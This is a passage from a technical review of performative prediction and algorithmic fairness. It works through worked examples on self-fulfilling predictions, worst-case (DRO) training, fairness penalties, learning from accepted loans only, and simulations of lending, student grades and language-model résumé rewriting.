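Even a learner who predicts the response perfectly may have a reason to push people apart. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, show this for a single yes-or-no outcome. Let p be the actual chance of a yes and θ the predicted chance, both measured as distances from 50 percent. The average squared error is then

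(θ − p)² + (¼ − p²).

The first term is the error in the predicted chance. The second is the uncertainty of the outcome, which is largest when yes and no are equally likely. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, a learner whose predictions influence the outcome can reduce the second term by pushing p away from zero.

Suppose that predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so that p = αθ + (1 − α)s, where s is what p would be without any influence and α is the strength of the influence. If α is below one half, the best prediction is

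θ = (1 − α)s / (1 − 2α),

up to the limits of 0 and 100 percent. For example, if α is 0.3 and the chance would otherwise be 60 percent, the best prediction is 67.5 percent, which raises the actual chance to about 62 percent. Ordinary retraining would predict 60 percent and leave the chance there. Its average squared error would be 0.240 instead of 0.238.

If α is at least 0.5, the best prediction is always 0 or 100 percent unless s is zero. Suppose α is 0.5 and a learner makes separate predictions for two groups whose chances would otherwise be 51 and 49 percent. The best predictions are 100 and 0 percent, which move the actual chances to 75.5 and 24.5 percent. The gap between the groups grows from 2 percentage points to 51, while the average squared error falls by only 2 percent.

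Optimizing can distort the population less than ordinary retraining does. Tsoy and colleagues find that this happens when predictions are self-defeating (α is negative), as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts that it will be busy. With α = −0.3 and a chance that would otherwise be 60 percent, retraining once moves it to 54 percent and the optimal prediction moves it to about 56. But if the learner updates faster than people can respond, and predictions influence them strongly, the best strategy can be to swing between extreme predictions, so that traffic keeps switching between roads.

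These results cover one binary outcome and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues expect that the incentive to reduce uncertainty applies more widely, because squared error also splits into these two terms for many other kinds of outcome.

### What to record besides the average

The simplest addition to the average is the spread of scores. In the example with scores from 0 to 1, the variance stays at 0.083 if everyone moves by 1, but rises to 1.083 if half move by 2 and the rest don't move. A wider spread doesn't prove that the population has split, because a population with one broad peak could have the same mean (2.25) and variance (7.3) as the two-peaked population in the worked example.

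Counting the peaks would distinguish these two cases if there were enough records to tell a real trough from chance variation. But a small cluster, like the upper one when x is 6 in the worked example, may not form its own peak. Following individuals is more informative, because if the lender can match this year's applicants to last year's records, it can check whether everyone moved by about 1 or some moved by 2 and others not at all.

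A monitor should also record errors separately for each cluster. In the worked example, 7 percent of the unqualified people in the lower component score above the cutoff of 2.25, compared with 93 percent of those in the upper component. The clusters needn't match categories the lender already tracks, such as age or sex, so error rates could look equal across those categories while differing greatly between clusters.

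A lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes, so it can find mistaken approvals in the upper cluster but not mistaken refusals in the lower one. To measure the mistaken refusals, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

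## What worst-case training and fairness penalties do inside the loop

A lender that can't predict how applicants will respond could train for the worst case by choosing the model that does best on the most damaging population it considers possible. Or it could add a penalty to its training objective that grows when one group has much higher losses than another. Both methods can reduce gaps between groups on fixed data. Inside the retraining loop, they can keep a group from leaving, but they can also miss a gap between groups or prevent retraining from converging.

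### A guarantee for groups that nobody has identified

Worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimization (DRO), replaces the average loss with the highest average loss over a set of distributions. Hashimoto and colleagues use all distributions Q that are close enough to the current distribution P:

R_dro(θ; r) = the maximum of Risk(θ, Q) over all Q with χ²(Q, P) ≤ r.

The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q, P) is the average over the current data of (w − 1)², where w is the weight that Q gives a record relative to P. The learner deploys the model with the lowest R_dro.

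Every Q in the set is a reweighted version of the current data. If the radius r is large enough, one of these versions contains only the members of group k, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues set r = (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest share of the population that a group might have. To protect every group that makes up at least 20 percent of users, the learner sets r to 16 and doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. (A radius of 1/α − 1, which is 4 here, would already be enough.)

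In practice, the learner picks a threshold, ignores everyone whose loss is below it, and minimizes the average squared excess above it. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people have the value 1 and 30 percent have the value 0. Worst-case training with any radius of at least 0.19 predicts 0.5 instead of 0.7. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, so the average rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

The guarantee is tightest when all members of a group have similar losses. Suppose group A is 80 percent of the population, and a quarter of its members have a loss of 0.8 while the rest have a loss of 0. Everyone in group B has a loss of 0.3. Group A has the lower average loss (0.2), but worst-case training concentrates on the people with the highest losses, who are all in A.

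Partly for this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The high-loss people it protects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They also warn that an adversary could add high-loss records, which the method can't easily distinguish from a real minority.

### Keeping groups in the data

Worst-case training can stop the loop in which badly served groups leave. In the example from Jin and colleagues where group A drives out group B, worst-case training predicts 0.5, which gives both groups the same loss, so their shares stay at 70 and 30 percent. In the example from Hashimoto and colleagues with values of 1 and −1, ordinary retraining increases a surplus of 100 users to 110. Worst-case training keeps the prediction at 0, so the surplus falls to about 37 and then to 14.

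Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups and found that ordinary retraining left almost no data from one of them, while worst-case training kept that group's accuracy at about 80 percent. In a separate test with a 1 percent minority, accuracy for that group was still 75 percent. In their simulation of three groups, ordinary retraining always ended with one group dominating, while worst-case training always returned the groups to equal shares.

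The guarantee lasts only while each group stays above the share that the learner chose to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group will stay above that share if its loss is low enough in every round. Suppose the learner protects groups of at least 20 percent, no group keeps more than 90 percent of its members in any round, and one group makes up 30 percent of new users. The proof then requires that group to keep at least 85 percent of its members each round. They concede that such a condition is hard to verify in practice. Worst-case training minimizes the highest loss, but that loss may still be too high to keep enough of a group's members.

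### Responses outside the set

Reweighting can't bring back a group that has already left, because there are no records to reweight. It also can't represent people who move to scores that nobody had before.

A split can lie far outside the set even when all the resulting scores were already possible at the start. In the earlier worked example based on Conger and colleagues' model, unqualified applicants split into components centered on 0 and 4.5, and the share of them scoring above 4.5 rises from about 0.1 percent to about 25 percent. The chi-squared divergence between the starting and final populations is about 2,000, so worst-case training with a radius of 16 doesn't cover this split.

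A different distance, such as the earth mover's distance, could include such movements. It measures how far people move on average. In another earlier example, scores start evenly spread from 0 to 1, and either everyone gains 1 point or a random half gain 2. Both resulting populations are at an earth mover's distance of 1 from the original.

But a set that includes both cases also includes much worse ones. A cutoff of 2.8 approves at most 10 percent of the unqualified applicants in these two cases. To guarantee the same limit for every population within distance 1, the lender would need a cutoff of 10.95, because the top tenth of applicants could gain 10 points each while the others stay the same. A cutoff that high might also refuse nearly all qualified applicants.

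Worst-case training treats changes in the population as adversarial, and Conger and colleagues criticize earlier work for doing the same. However, their 2024 comparison of methods tested a mean-based learner and plain gradient descent, not worst-case training.

### The lender's worst case and the applicant's

Worst-case training protects against whatever raises the learner's loss, which may not be what harms applicants most. If the learner's loss is simply its error rate, worst-case training may not change its decisions at all. For a model with error rate e, the highest error rate within the chi-squared set is

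e + √(r e(1 − e)),

up to a maximum of 1. This rises with e, so the model with the lowest worst-case error rate is also the one with the lowest ordinary error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues mention the underlying problem, which is that the worst case can consist entirely of people the model misclassifies, whatever group they belong to.

This affects the cutoff example from Jin and colleagues, in which the larger group can inflate its scores much more than the smaller one can. The smaller group's share is 30 percent, for which the formula gives a radius of 5.4. At that radius, worst-case training produces the same cutoffs as ordinary retraining and settles at 0.625, where almost a quarter of the qualified people in the smaller group are rejected. A smoother loss, such as the logistic loss that Hashimoto and colleagues use for training, could lead to a different cutoff.

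A learner that knows the groups could instead minimize the higher of their two error rates. The cutoff would then settle at about 0.559, and the learner would misclassify 5.3 percent of each group. But the errors in the larger group would all be approvals of unqualified people, while those in the smaller group would all be refusals, affecting about 11 percent of its qualified members.

A lender that fears defaults much more than missed business will set its cutoff to guard against the applicants who can game its model most successfully. In the earlier example based on Hu and colleagues' model, members of group A can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and those of group B by up to 0.05. A cutoff of 0.7 excludes every unqualified applicant in both groups, but it also excludes the 30 percent of qualified people in group B who can't raise their scores enough to pass.

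### A cycle created by refitting

Jin and colleagues argue that repeating worst-case training can also prevent convergence. In their example, members of group a have the value 1, members of group b have the value −1, and the model predicts one number, θ, for everyone. Group a's share of the population is 0.5 × (1 + θ), so each group grows when the prediction moves towards its value. The loss is the squared error, and the radius of the chi-squared set is 1/6. Group a starts with 40 percent of the population, the share that θ = −0.2 would produce.

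| Round | Previous model | Actual shares of a and b | Worst mix for the previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 40% and 60% | 60% and 40% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 60% and 40% | 40% and 60% | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 40% and 60% | 60% and 40% | 0.2 |

The model swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. The example is the same in the version that Jin and colleagues published in 2026.

These steps find the worst mix for the previous model and then fit the best new model to that mix. This doesn't solve the worst-case problem, because worst-case training as defined above chooses the new model by its own worst case. It would choose θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1, so every mix has a loss of 1. Any other θ has a loss of 1 + θ² on an equal mix, which is in the set, so its worst-case loss is above 1. In the first round, the model θ = 0.2 has a worst-case loss of 1.26.

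The correct choice is therefore 0. It produces equal shares, and the next round of training returns 0 again. If group a started with 90 percent of the population, the successive models would be 0.43, 0.02 and 0.

The cycle would occur even if people didn't respond. If each group always made up half the population, the same two steps would make the model swing between about 0.38 and −0.38 from any starting point other than 0, because the worst mix jumps from one edge of the set to the other whenever the model crosses zero.

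The population in the example also responds too strongly for the ordinary theory to apply. Changing the model by d moves the population by an earth mover's distance of d, so ε is 1, but the condition for populations with memory requires ε below one half for this loss. Under ordinary retraining, every model between −1 and 1 would be a stable point. The example shows a danger in a common shortcut, but it doesn't show that worst-case training itself fails to converge.

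### Penalizing differences between groups

A learner that knows the groups can add a penalty for unequal losses. One version minimizes

Risk + ρ × Σ pₛ (Riskₛ − Risk)²,

where pₛ is group s's share, Riskₛ is its average loss, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The sum is the variance of the group losses.

Jin and colleagues point out that this objective can stop being convex, even when the loss is strongly convex. In their example, two groups of equal size never change. Everyone in group a has x = 1 and y = −1, everyone in group b has x = 2 and y = 1, and the model predicts θx. With ρ = 0.6, the objective curves downward at θ = 1, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem.

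The penalty has two minima because two models make the groups' losses equal. At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1, and at θ = 2 both have a loss of 9. The variance is zero in both cases, so the penalty alone doesn't favor the better model. In general, an objective with two minima can make retraining unstable, because a small change in the data can move the best fit from one minimum to the other.

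In this example, though, retraining converges. The objective has only one minimum, at about 0.07, and every refit returns it because the data never change. The penalty also narrows the gap between the groups' losses. Without it, the best model is 0.2, and the penalty changes the losses from 1.44 and 0.36 to about 1.14 and 0.75.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues treat convexity as necessary for convergence and conclude that the algorithm fails. In the 2026 version, they more carefully say that convergence can't be ensured. In the 2024 version, they also simulate a different problem, in which the learner estimates a population's average and groups shrink when their losses are high. With this penalty at a strength of 0.5, retraining didn't converge. So the penalty can fail inside the loop, even though the example with fixed groups doesn't show it.

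### Three replacements

Jin and colleagues propose three other objectives designed to be both fairer and stable. They want both properties because a model that treats groups equally on today's data may not do so after people respond to it.

- The group penalty adds ρ × Σ pₛ Riskₛ², the average of the squared group losses.
- The individual penalty adds ρ times the average of each person's squared loss, so the learner doesn't need to know the groups.
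- Reweighting multiplies each group's weight in training by 1 + ρ times its loss in the previous round, and then rescales the weights.

The average squared group loss equals the variance of the group losses plus the square of the overall loss. The group penalty therefore includes the earlier variance penalty, and the extra term makes it convex whenever the loss is convex and nonnegative. The extra term also gives groups with equal losses of 9 a much larger penalty than groups with equal losses of 1.

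The individual penalty has a similar effect to the group penalty when everyone in a group has about the same loss. When losses vary a lot within groups, the individual penalty gives extra weight to people who are hard to predict, regardless of group.

None of the three would keep group B in the data in Jin and colleagues' own example of a group being driven out. With shares of 70 and 30 percent and ρ = 1, the group penalty lowers the prediction from 0.7 to about 0.63. A's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.14 and B's falls from 0.49 to 0.39, but A's is still lower. A's share therefore still grows, and A makes up the whole population after eight rounds instead of six. A stronger penalty slows this further but doesn't stop it, because the prediction always stays closer to the larger group's value.

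The penalty can determine whether equal shares are stable when something else pulls the shares together. Without a penalty, equal shares are stable only if new users, half of them from each group, replace more than one sixth (16.7 percent) of the population each round. With the penalty at ρ = 1, replacing 10.7 percent is enough.

### How strong the penalty can be

Jin and colleagues prove that a unique fair stable point exists, and that retraining converges to it, if

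ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1,

along with the conditions for ordinary retraining. Here β̃ replaces the smoothness β of the original loss and grows with the penalty:

- β̃ = (1 + 2ρℓ̄)β + 2ρg² for the two penalties
- β̃ = (1 + ρℓ̄)β for reweighting

Here ℓ̄ is the largest possible loss and g is the largest possible slope of the loss. For squared loss with all values between 0 and 1, the inequality allows ε up to 1/2 without a penalty. With ρ = 1, the limit falls to 1/3 for reweighting and 1/8 for the two penalties. The 2024 version by Jin and colleagues left out the g² term and so would have allowed 1/4 for the two penalties. A stronger penalty therefore requires a milder response from people, though the condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

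However, the theorem is wrong for reweighting. Its proof treats the losses from the previous round as fixed multipliers, but they change whenever the model does. Suppose 60 percent of people have the value 1, 40 percent have the value −1, and nobody responds to the model. Then ε is 0, so the condition holds for any ρ. The first model is 0.2. With ρ = 2, the next four are about −0.06, 0.28, −0.17 and 0.40, and the swings grow until the model alternates between about 0.76 and −0.62.

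This is the same fault as in the worst-case example, because the learner chooses the weights for the previous model and then refits. Milder reweighting avoids it. If the two groups are equally large, small deviations die out when ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The two penalties use the new model's losses, so they avoid this problem. With ρ = 2, they would return about 0.08 in every round.

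### When a stronger penalty narrows the gap

On fixed data, a stronger penalty on group losses narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. Inside the loop, the penalty also changes who stays, so its effect on the gap is less obvious. Jin and colleagues prove that a stronger group penalty never widens the gap at the stable point, but their proof covers only two groups whose members don't change, so the model affects only each group's share of the population.

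The proof also assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss, and that a model with a larger gap in losses leads to a larger gap in shares. These assumptions suit a recommendation service whose badly served users leave, but not the lending example with the cutoff of 0.625, where the shares are fixed and people change their scores. In that example, the larger group also starts with the higher error rate.

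If members of each group can change too, the gap in losses may depend on those changes as well as on the penalty. Jin and colleagues describe a minority that shrinks so much that its members adopt the majority's tastes, which would close the gap.

The 2026 version adds a formula for weak penalties. If Δ is the gap without a penalty, a small ρ reduces it by about

2ρ × pₐ × p_b × Δ × vᵀH⁻¹v.

The vector v is the difference between the slopes of the two groups' losses, and H is the curvature of the average loss. The reduction in the gap is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares, so a weak penalty does little for a very small group. For groups with the values 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 narrows the gap by about 8 percent if the shares are 70 and 30 percent, but by less than 1 percent if they are 98 and 2 percent. These figures assume the shares stay fixed.

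### Worst-case methods built for changing populations

Several researchers have combined worst-case training with performative prediction. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) does so to protect minorities. According to Jin and colleagues, its method converges if the worst-case objective is strongly convex and smooth and the worst-case distribution changes only mildly with the model. The smoothness condition is demanding because a worst case can jump when the model changes slightly, as in the example with values of 1 and −1.

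*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) uses a worst case for a different purpose, to protect the learner if its model of how people respond is wrong. This could help a lender that has misjudged its applicants, but the aim is a low average loss for the lender.

A newer method comes from Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*. It allows people's features to move to new values. In each round, the learner takes every record ξ and finds the altered record ζ that maximizes

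ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ζ‖².

The first term is the current model's loss on the altered record, and the second is a penalty for moving the record. The learner then fits the next model to the altered records. A larger λ keeps the altered records closer to the real ones, so it gives less protection.

The learner again prepares for the previous model's worst case and then refits. Wang and colleagues prove that this converges anyway if λ is large enough to give every record a single worst alteration, and if

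(aε + b)/γ < 1.

The constant a measures how strongly changes in the data affect the slope of the worst-case loss. The constant b is how far the altered records shift when the model changes, multiplied by how much that shift affects the next fit. Because b doesn't depend on ε, the condition can fail even if people never respond. This is how the theorem rules out the kind of cycle that Jin and colleagues found.

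Wang and colleagues test the new method on American credit records, assuming that applicants can respond by changing three features. Ordinary training is more accurate when people don't respond, but when they do, both the new method and an older worst-case method that reweights records are more accurate than ordinary training on the resulting population.

Wang and colleagues report results for the whole population, so they don't show who benefits. Their simulation also couldn't have produced a split, because every applicant moves by the same amount in the same direction. They suggest that accuracy improves with stronger responses because the method makes the two classes easier to separate. This explanation is doubtful, since moving everyone identically leaves the distances between people unchanged.

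### Learning only from accepted applicants

All these methods assume that the learner eventually sees every outcome, but a lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on those loans alone can fail badly.

In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and 1 for the other 10 percent. The lender scores applicants by θx, where θ lies between 0 and some limit B, and accepts those who score at least 0. With complete data, the best model is θ = 0, which accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only people with x = 1, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans pushes θ up to B, and the lender goes on refusing 90 percent of applicants, even if nobody responds to the model.

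Valdrighi and colleagues propose a worst case over the missing outcomes. For accepted applicants, the lender uses the actual loss. For each refused applicant, it assumes only that the chance of repayment lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and uses a smooth upper bound on the expected loss:

ℓ₀ + log(exp(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + exp(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

Here ℓ₁ is the loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ is the loss if not.

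They prove that if retraining with complete data would converge, their method ends up within a limited distance of the same stable point. The distance is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people and can place those people's chances of repayment within a narrower range. They don't prove that the method itself converges.

A model close to the right one can still make very different decisions. In the example where everyone would repay, suppose the lender knows nothing about refused applicants, so l is 0 and u is 1. Even if B is very large, the method then settles at θ ≈ 0.105, close to the correct value of 0. But it gives people with x = −1 a 47 percent chance of repayment, just below the 50 percent cutoff, so it still refuses all of them. If the lender could rule out a repayment chance below about 11 percent, the method would return to θ = 0 and accept everyone.

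The lender can use past loans to similar people to tighten its upper and lower limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose this chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants. If 40 percent of accepted people with certain features repay, a refused applicant one unit away has a 25 to 55 percent chance of repaying. As successive models accept different people, the lender learns about more of the population and the limits can narrow.

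Valdrighi and colleagues test this in a simulation based on American credit scores, with Black and white applicants. After each deployment, scores rise for people who are more likely than not to repay and fall for the rest. Both the rises and the falls are larger for people with a higher predicted chance of repayment. Over 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits for refused applicants narrows to 0.08. Among the methods that use incomplete data, theirs comes closest to the stable point a lender would reach if it saw every outcome.

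This study measures a group outcome, the difference between Black and white applicants' average predicted chances of repayment. The training objective separately penalizes differences between the groups' average scores, and this penalty doesn't require repayment data. The simulation therefore tests whether a fairness penalty still works when outcomes are missing, not whether worst-case training alone reduces inequality.

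To calculate the tighter limits, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people. In the main simulation, the lender knows this rate. If it uses a strict cutoff, it can't learn the rate from accepted applicants alone, because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the rate by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

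## Simulations on real datasets

A semi-synthetic simulation of lending uses real data on borrowers' incomes, debts, late payments and defaults. These data determine how much the groups overlap and how closely each feature is related to default. The researcher decides which features people can change and by how much, whether people influence each other, and what makes them leave.

A credit dataset doesn't record what would have happened if a borrower had had different features. If a simulated applicant pays down a credit card, the data can't establish whether doing so would have made the real applicant more likely to repay the loan. Many simulations keep the original outcome, which implicitly assumes that every change is gaming.

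### Leaving because of errors

Jin and colleagues tested their fairer objectives on public credit records with ten features per person, splitting the people into two groups by age. In each round, the lender fits a logistic model. In response, people shift the features they can change by 0.1 times the model's weights, as in the lending model of Perdomo and colleagues. Each group's share of the population also changes with the model's loss on that group.

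Ordinary retraining led to the most unequal results. The group penalty, the individual penalty and reweighting all narrowed the gap in losses between the age groups and kept the smaller group's share higher. The individual penalty seemed to work best on these records, and reweighting in an experiment with synthetic data.

Jin and colleagues repeated the credit experiment with a shift ten times as strong, subgroups that responded at three different speeds, and delayed changes in the groups' shares. The pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on one particular strength or timing. But in every version, people leave because the model predicts their outcomes badly.

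The rule for leaving is easiest to examine in the experiment with digit images, where a group's next share is

(1 − 2m) × ½ × (its current share + the other group's loss ÷ the sum of both losses) + m.

The constant m, which is 0.1 here, prevents either group from vanishing. This rule has three consequences that have nothing to do with the data:

- Equal losses lead to equal shares, whatever the shares were before. A group with 30 percent of the population would rise to 42 percent, then 47, and approach 50. A real lender whose model was equally accurate for younger and older borrowers would have no reason to expect equal numbers of both.
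- Only the ratio of the losses matters. A group whose loss is always twice the other's settles at 39 percent, whether the losses are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.004 and 0.002.
- No group can settle below 17 percent, even if the other group's loss is zero, so the experiment can't show a group disappearing.

In the credit experiment, the two responses can also work against each other. A borrower who games the model successfully and then defaults causes a large loss. Under the rule for leaving, this loss counts as bad service and shrinks the borrower's group, even though the borrower got the loan.

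The digit experiment uses 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. It is weak evidence about people, but it tests the objectives on a small neural network, whose loss doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. Over 50 rounds, ordinary retraining again gave the most unequal results, and stronger penalties reduced the inequality. But at a strength of 0.3, the group penalty and reweighting became unstable and didn't converge.

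### Applicants who gain from errors

Conger and colleagues simulate 1,000 loan applicants, based on real loan records, who want the classifier to make mistakes. As in their model of applicants and a classifier, only people who should be refused respond, here by changing two of their eleven features. The classifier uses all eleven features and updates once for every 500 small steps the population takes.

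The two changeable features are age and the number of times a borrower has been at least 90 days late with a payment. Conger and colleagues chose them because this pair best distinguished eligible from ineligible applicants. Real applicants can't change their age or easily erase a late payment, so the simulation is best read as a test of the mathematics on realistic data.

Conger and colleagues assume that applicants exchange information about their applications, and compare two rules for how this affects them. Under the first rule, all applicants repel each other with the same force at any distance. Under the second, applicants repel each other if they are less than about 0.78 units apart (on normalized features) and attract each other if they are further apart, so they tend to move in swarms.

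The classifier's overall accuracy was about the same under both rules. Conger and colleagues also split the ineligible applicants by whether the classifier had correctly refused or wrongly approved them at the start. Under the repulsive rule, its final accuracy was 96 percent for those it had refused and 20 percent for those it had approved. Under the swarming rule, the figures were 90 and 9 percent.

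All these people are ineligible, so every error is an approval. In terms of who gets a loan, the results are:

| Ineligible applicants | Approved at the end, repulsive rule | Approved at the end, swarming rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at the start | 4% | 10% |
| Approved at the start | 80% | 91% |

The group with 9 percent accuracy does best in this model, although its low accuracy might suggest that it is the worst served. The lender bears the cost of these errors. Swarming helps both groups of ineligible applicants. It raises the chances of those initially approved by more percentage points, but it more than doubles the chances of those initially refused.

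The model counts any approval as a gain for the applicant. A real borrower who can't repay may end up with more debt and a worse credit record, so a wrongful approval could hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed these differences, because the extra wrongful approvals were either too few to affect it much or offset by fewer wrongful refusals of eligible people. Convergence is not guaranteed in this setting, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that they changed with the rule.

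### Copying better-scored students

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) studies whether a model can push girls and boys towards different habits, using records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The model predicts each student's final grade, from 0 to 20, using 23 features such as study time and absences. Students then respond once, and the school doesn't retrain the model.

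Each student imitates the student who offers the largest rise in predicted grade minus the effort of copying that student's features, but changes nothing if the effort exceeds the gain. For features where more is better, effort is the rise in rank within the student's own gender. For example, if a girl raises her study time from the 40th to the 70th percentile among girls, her effort for that feature is 0.3. Total effort is the average over all features, and may also include a fixed amount.

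This rule largely determines whom students copy. The cost of imitating someone of the other gender is prohibitive, so students copy only their own gender. The effort of changing ranks is also at most 1, while the reward is measured in grade points, so most students would copy someone near the top of their own gender unless the fixed costs are large. If the highest-scored girls and boys have different habits, the rule could separate the genders by itself.

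Heidari and colleagues measure separation with three indices that sociologists developed for residential segregation:

- Evenness uses the Atkinson index. Each student belongs to the "neighborhood" of the most similar student whom others imitate. If P is the overall share of girls and p is their share in a neighborhood, one common version of the index is 1 − (average of √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (P(1 − P)), where the average gives each student equal weight. It is 0 if every neighborhood has the same mix and 1 if none contains both genders. Two equally large neighborhoods with 80 and 20 percent girls would score 0.36.
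- Centralization is the share of girls whose predicted grade is above the average of about 11.9. A rise in this index is good for girls, at least if boys' predictions don't rise more.
- Clustering compares how close girls are to other girls with how close they are to everyone. The closeness of two students is e⁻ᵈ, where d is roughly the effort needed to get from one's features to the other's. The index is 0 if the genders are fully mixed. If there were equally many girls and boys, with all girls identical, all boys identical, and a distance of 1 between them, it would be 0.46.

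The simulations used a linear regression, a decision tree and a small neural network. Even with the same students and the same imitation rule, segregation could rise or fall after students responded, depending on the model and the segregation index.

Adding a weak fairness constraint to the linear regression clearly reduced clustering, but a strong one left the students more clustered than they had been at the start. Evenness barely changed. Heidari and colleagues explain that the constraint gives some girls better predictions without their changing anything, which gives them less reason to change but can also make them role models for other girls.

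Another of their comparisons depends less on whom students imitate. Two linear models had almost the same average error, 2.03 and 2.05 grade points, and similar errors for girls and boys. One used only features that students can change, while the other also used features such as parents' education and past failures. Extra study time raised the predicted grade only a quarter as much in the second model. Heidari and colleagues calculated the most each student could gain after subtracting effort. The average gain differed between girls and boys by 0.04 for the first model and 0.53 for the second.

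That result depends on how one defines the disadvantage. When Heidari and colleagues instead measured the effort students need for a given gain, the same linear model could be unfair to girls, unfair to boys or fair to both, depending on the size of the gain.

### Résumés rewritten by language models

Job applicants can now respond to a screening system by having a language model rewrite their résumé, and researchers can run the same rewriting instead of assuming its effect. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) did this with 520 real résumés, half from project managers and half from user interface designers. An open-source program scored each résumé by how closely its words matched a job advertisement. The study counted candidates as qualified if their occupation matched the job.

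Cohen and colleagues still assumed which applicants had access to which tools. They randomly assigned half of the résumés to an advantaged group that could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the rest to a group with a weaker model or none. They also assumed that candidates submit whichever version of their résumé scores higher, although real applicants can't see their scores. Because the assignment was random, lasting differences between the groups should mostly come from the tools.

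GPT-4o raised the scores of 75 percent of the résumés, while the cheaper model Mixtral raised the scores of only half. For one project manager job, the stronger models made unqualified candidates look as good as qualified candidates who had not used a model.

The employer then chose a cutoff that accepted almost no unqualified candidates. Cohen and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the employer has GPT-4o rewrite every submitted résumé and uses the higher of the original and rewritten résumés' scores. The table shows the share of qualified candidates accepted and, in brackets, the gap between the groups in percentage points.

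| Other group's tool | Job | Submitted résumé only | With the employer's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% (10) | 14% (5) |
| None | Designer | 22% (27) | 38% (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% (9) | 11% (8) |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% (15) | 30% (8) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 12% (4) | 13% (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 33% (0) | 36% (1) |

The remedy can work, as a simple example shows. Suppose a qualified candidate's original résumé would fail, and rewriting gets it accepted with probability 0.6 in the advantaged group and 0.2 in the other. If the employer's own rewrite succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the first, the chances of acceptance rise to 0.84 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16 because, in each group, the employer's rewrite succeeds for 60 percent of the candidates who would otherwise have failed.

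This calculation assumes the cutoff stays the same. The employer's rewrite can also raise the scores of unqualified candidates, which could force the employer to raise the cutoff. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best cutoff doesn't change if the employer's model is no stronger than the advantaged group's. In a check of the project manager job, the cutoff rose slightly, from 84.3 to 86.1.

The size of the gap depends on which tools people can get. It nearly vanished when the other group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, but Cohen and colleagues warn that future paid models could again be much better than free ones. Tools have changed a lot since this experiment, so its percentages don't describe current applicants.

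The employer's scoring program matters too. Cohen and colleagues used one that compares words, but an employer might use a language model, which could favor text like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studies this possibility with 2,484 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. If screening models have this preference, an applicant's advantage could depend on using the same model as the employer, not only on using a better one.

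Cohen and colleagues fitted the cutoff once, after candidates had rewritten their résumés. They didn't study what happens if candidates learn about the new cutoff and respond again.

### Lending that changes people's wealth

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, simulate a much longer process, in which loans change people's wealth and how often they apply. Their simulator starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on an American census dataset. The dataset covers income and demographics but not loans, so the simulator generates each person's loan size and chance of default.

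Palit and colleagues simulated a lender whose borrowers become wealthier each time they repay a loan. A group applies more often if its members are wealthier on average or if the lender has recently approved many of them. The lender learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) over 1,000 episodes of 200 decisions each, and then operates for another 3,000 episodes. The researchers compared lenders that account for how their decisions affect future applications with lenders that don't, and ran each version ten times.

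| Lender | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain ÷ women's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response, seeks only profit | 1.1 | 3,138 | 10.4 |
| Anticipates the response, seeks only profit | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Anticipates, also penalizes unequal approval of creditworthy people | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Anticipates, also penalizes unequal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

Penalizing unequal approval made little difference because the lender soon equalized approval. The penalty then faded, and the lender went back to seeking profit. Men started out wealthier, so they applied more often and received about four times as many loans per person. Creditworthy women who applied had the same chance of approval as creditworthy men, but fewer and fewer women applied. The share of women who got a loan in an episode peaked at about 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent.

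Palit and colleagues argue that any asymmetry between the groups comes from the lender's policy, because both groups respond to approvals in the same way. But the lender in the first row ended up approving nearly everyone, and men still gained ten times as much as women. So the assumption that wealthier groups apply more often can produce a large gap even when the lender treats everyone alike.

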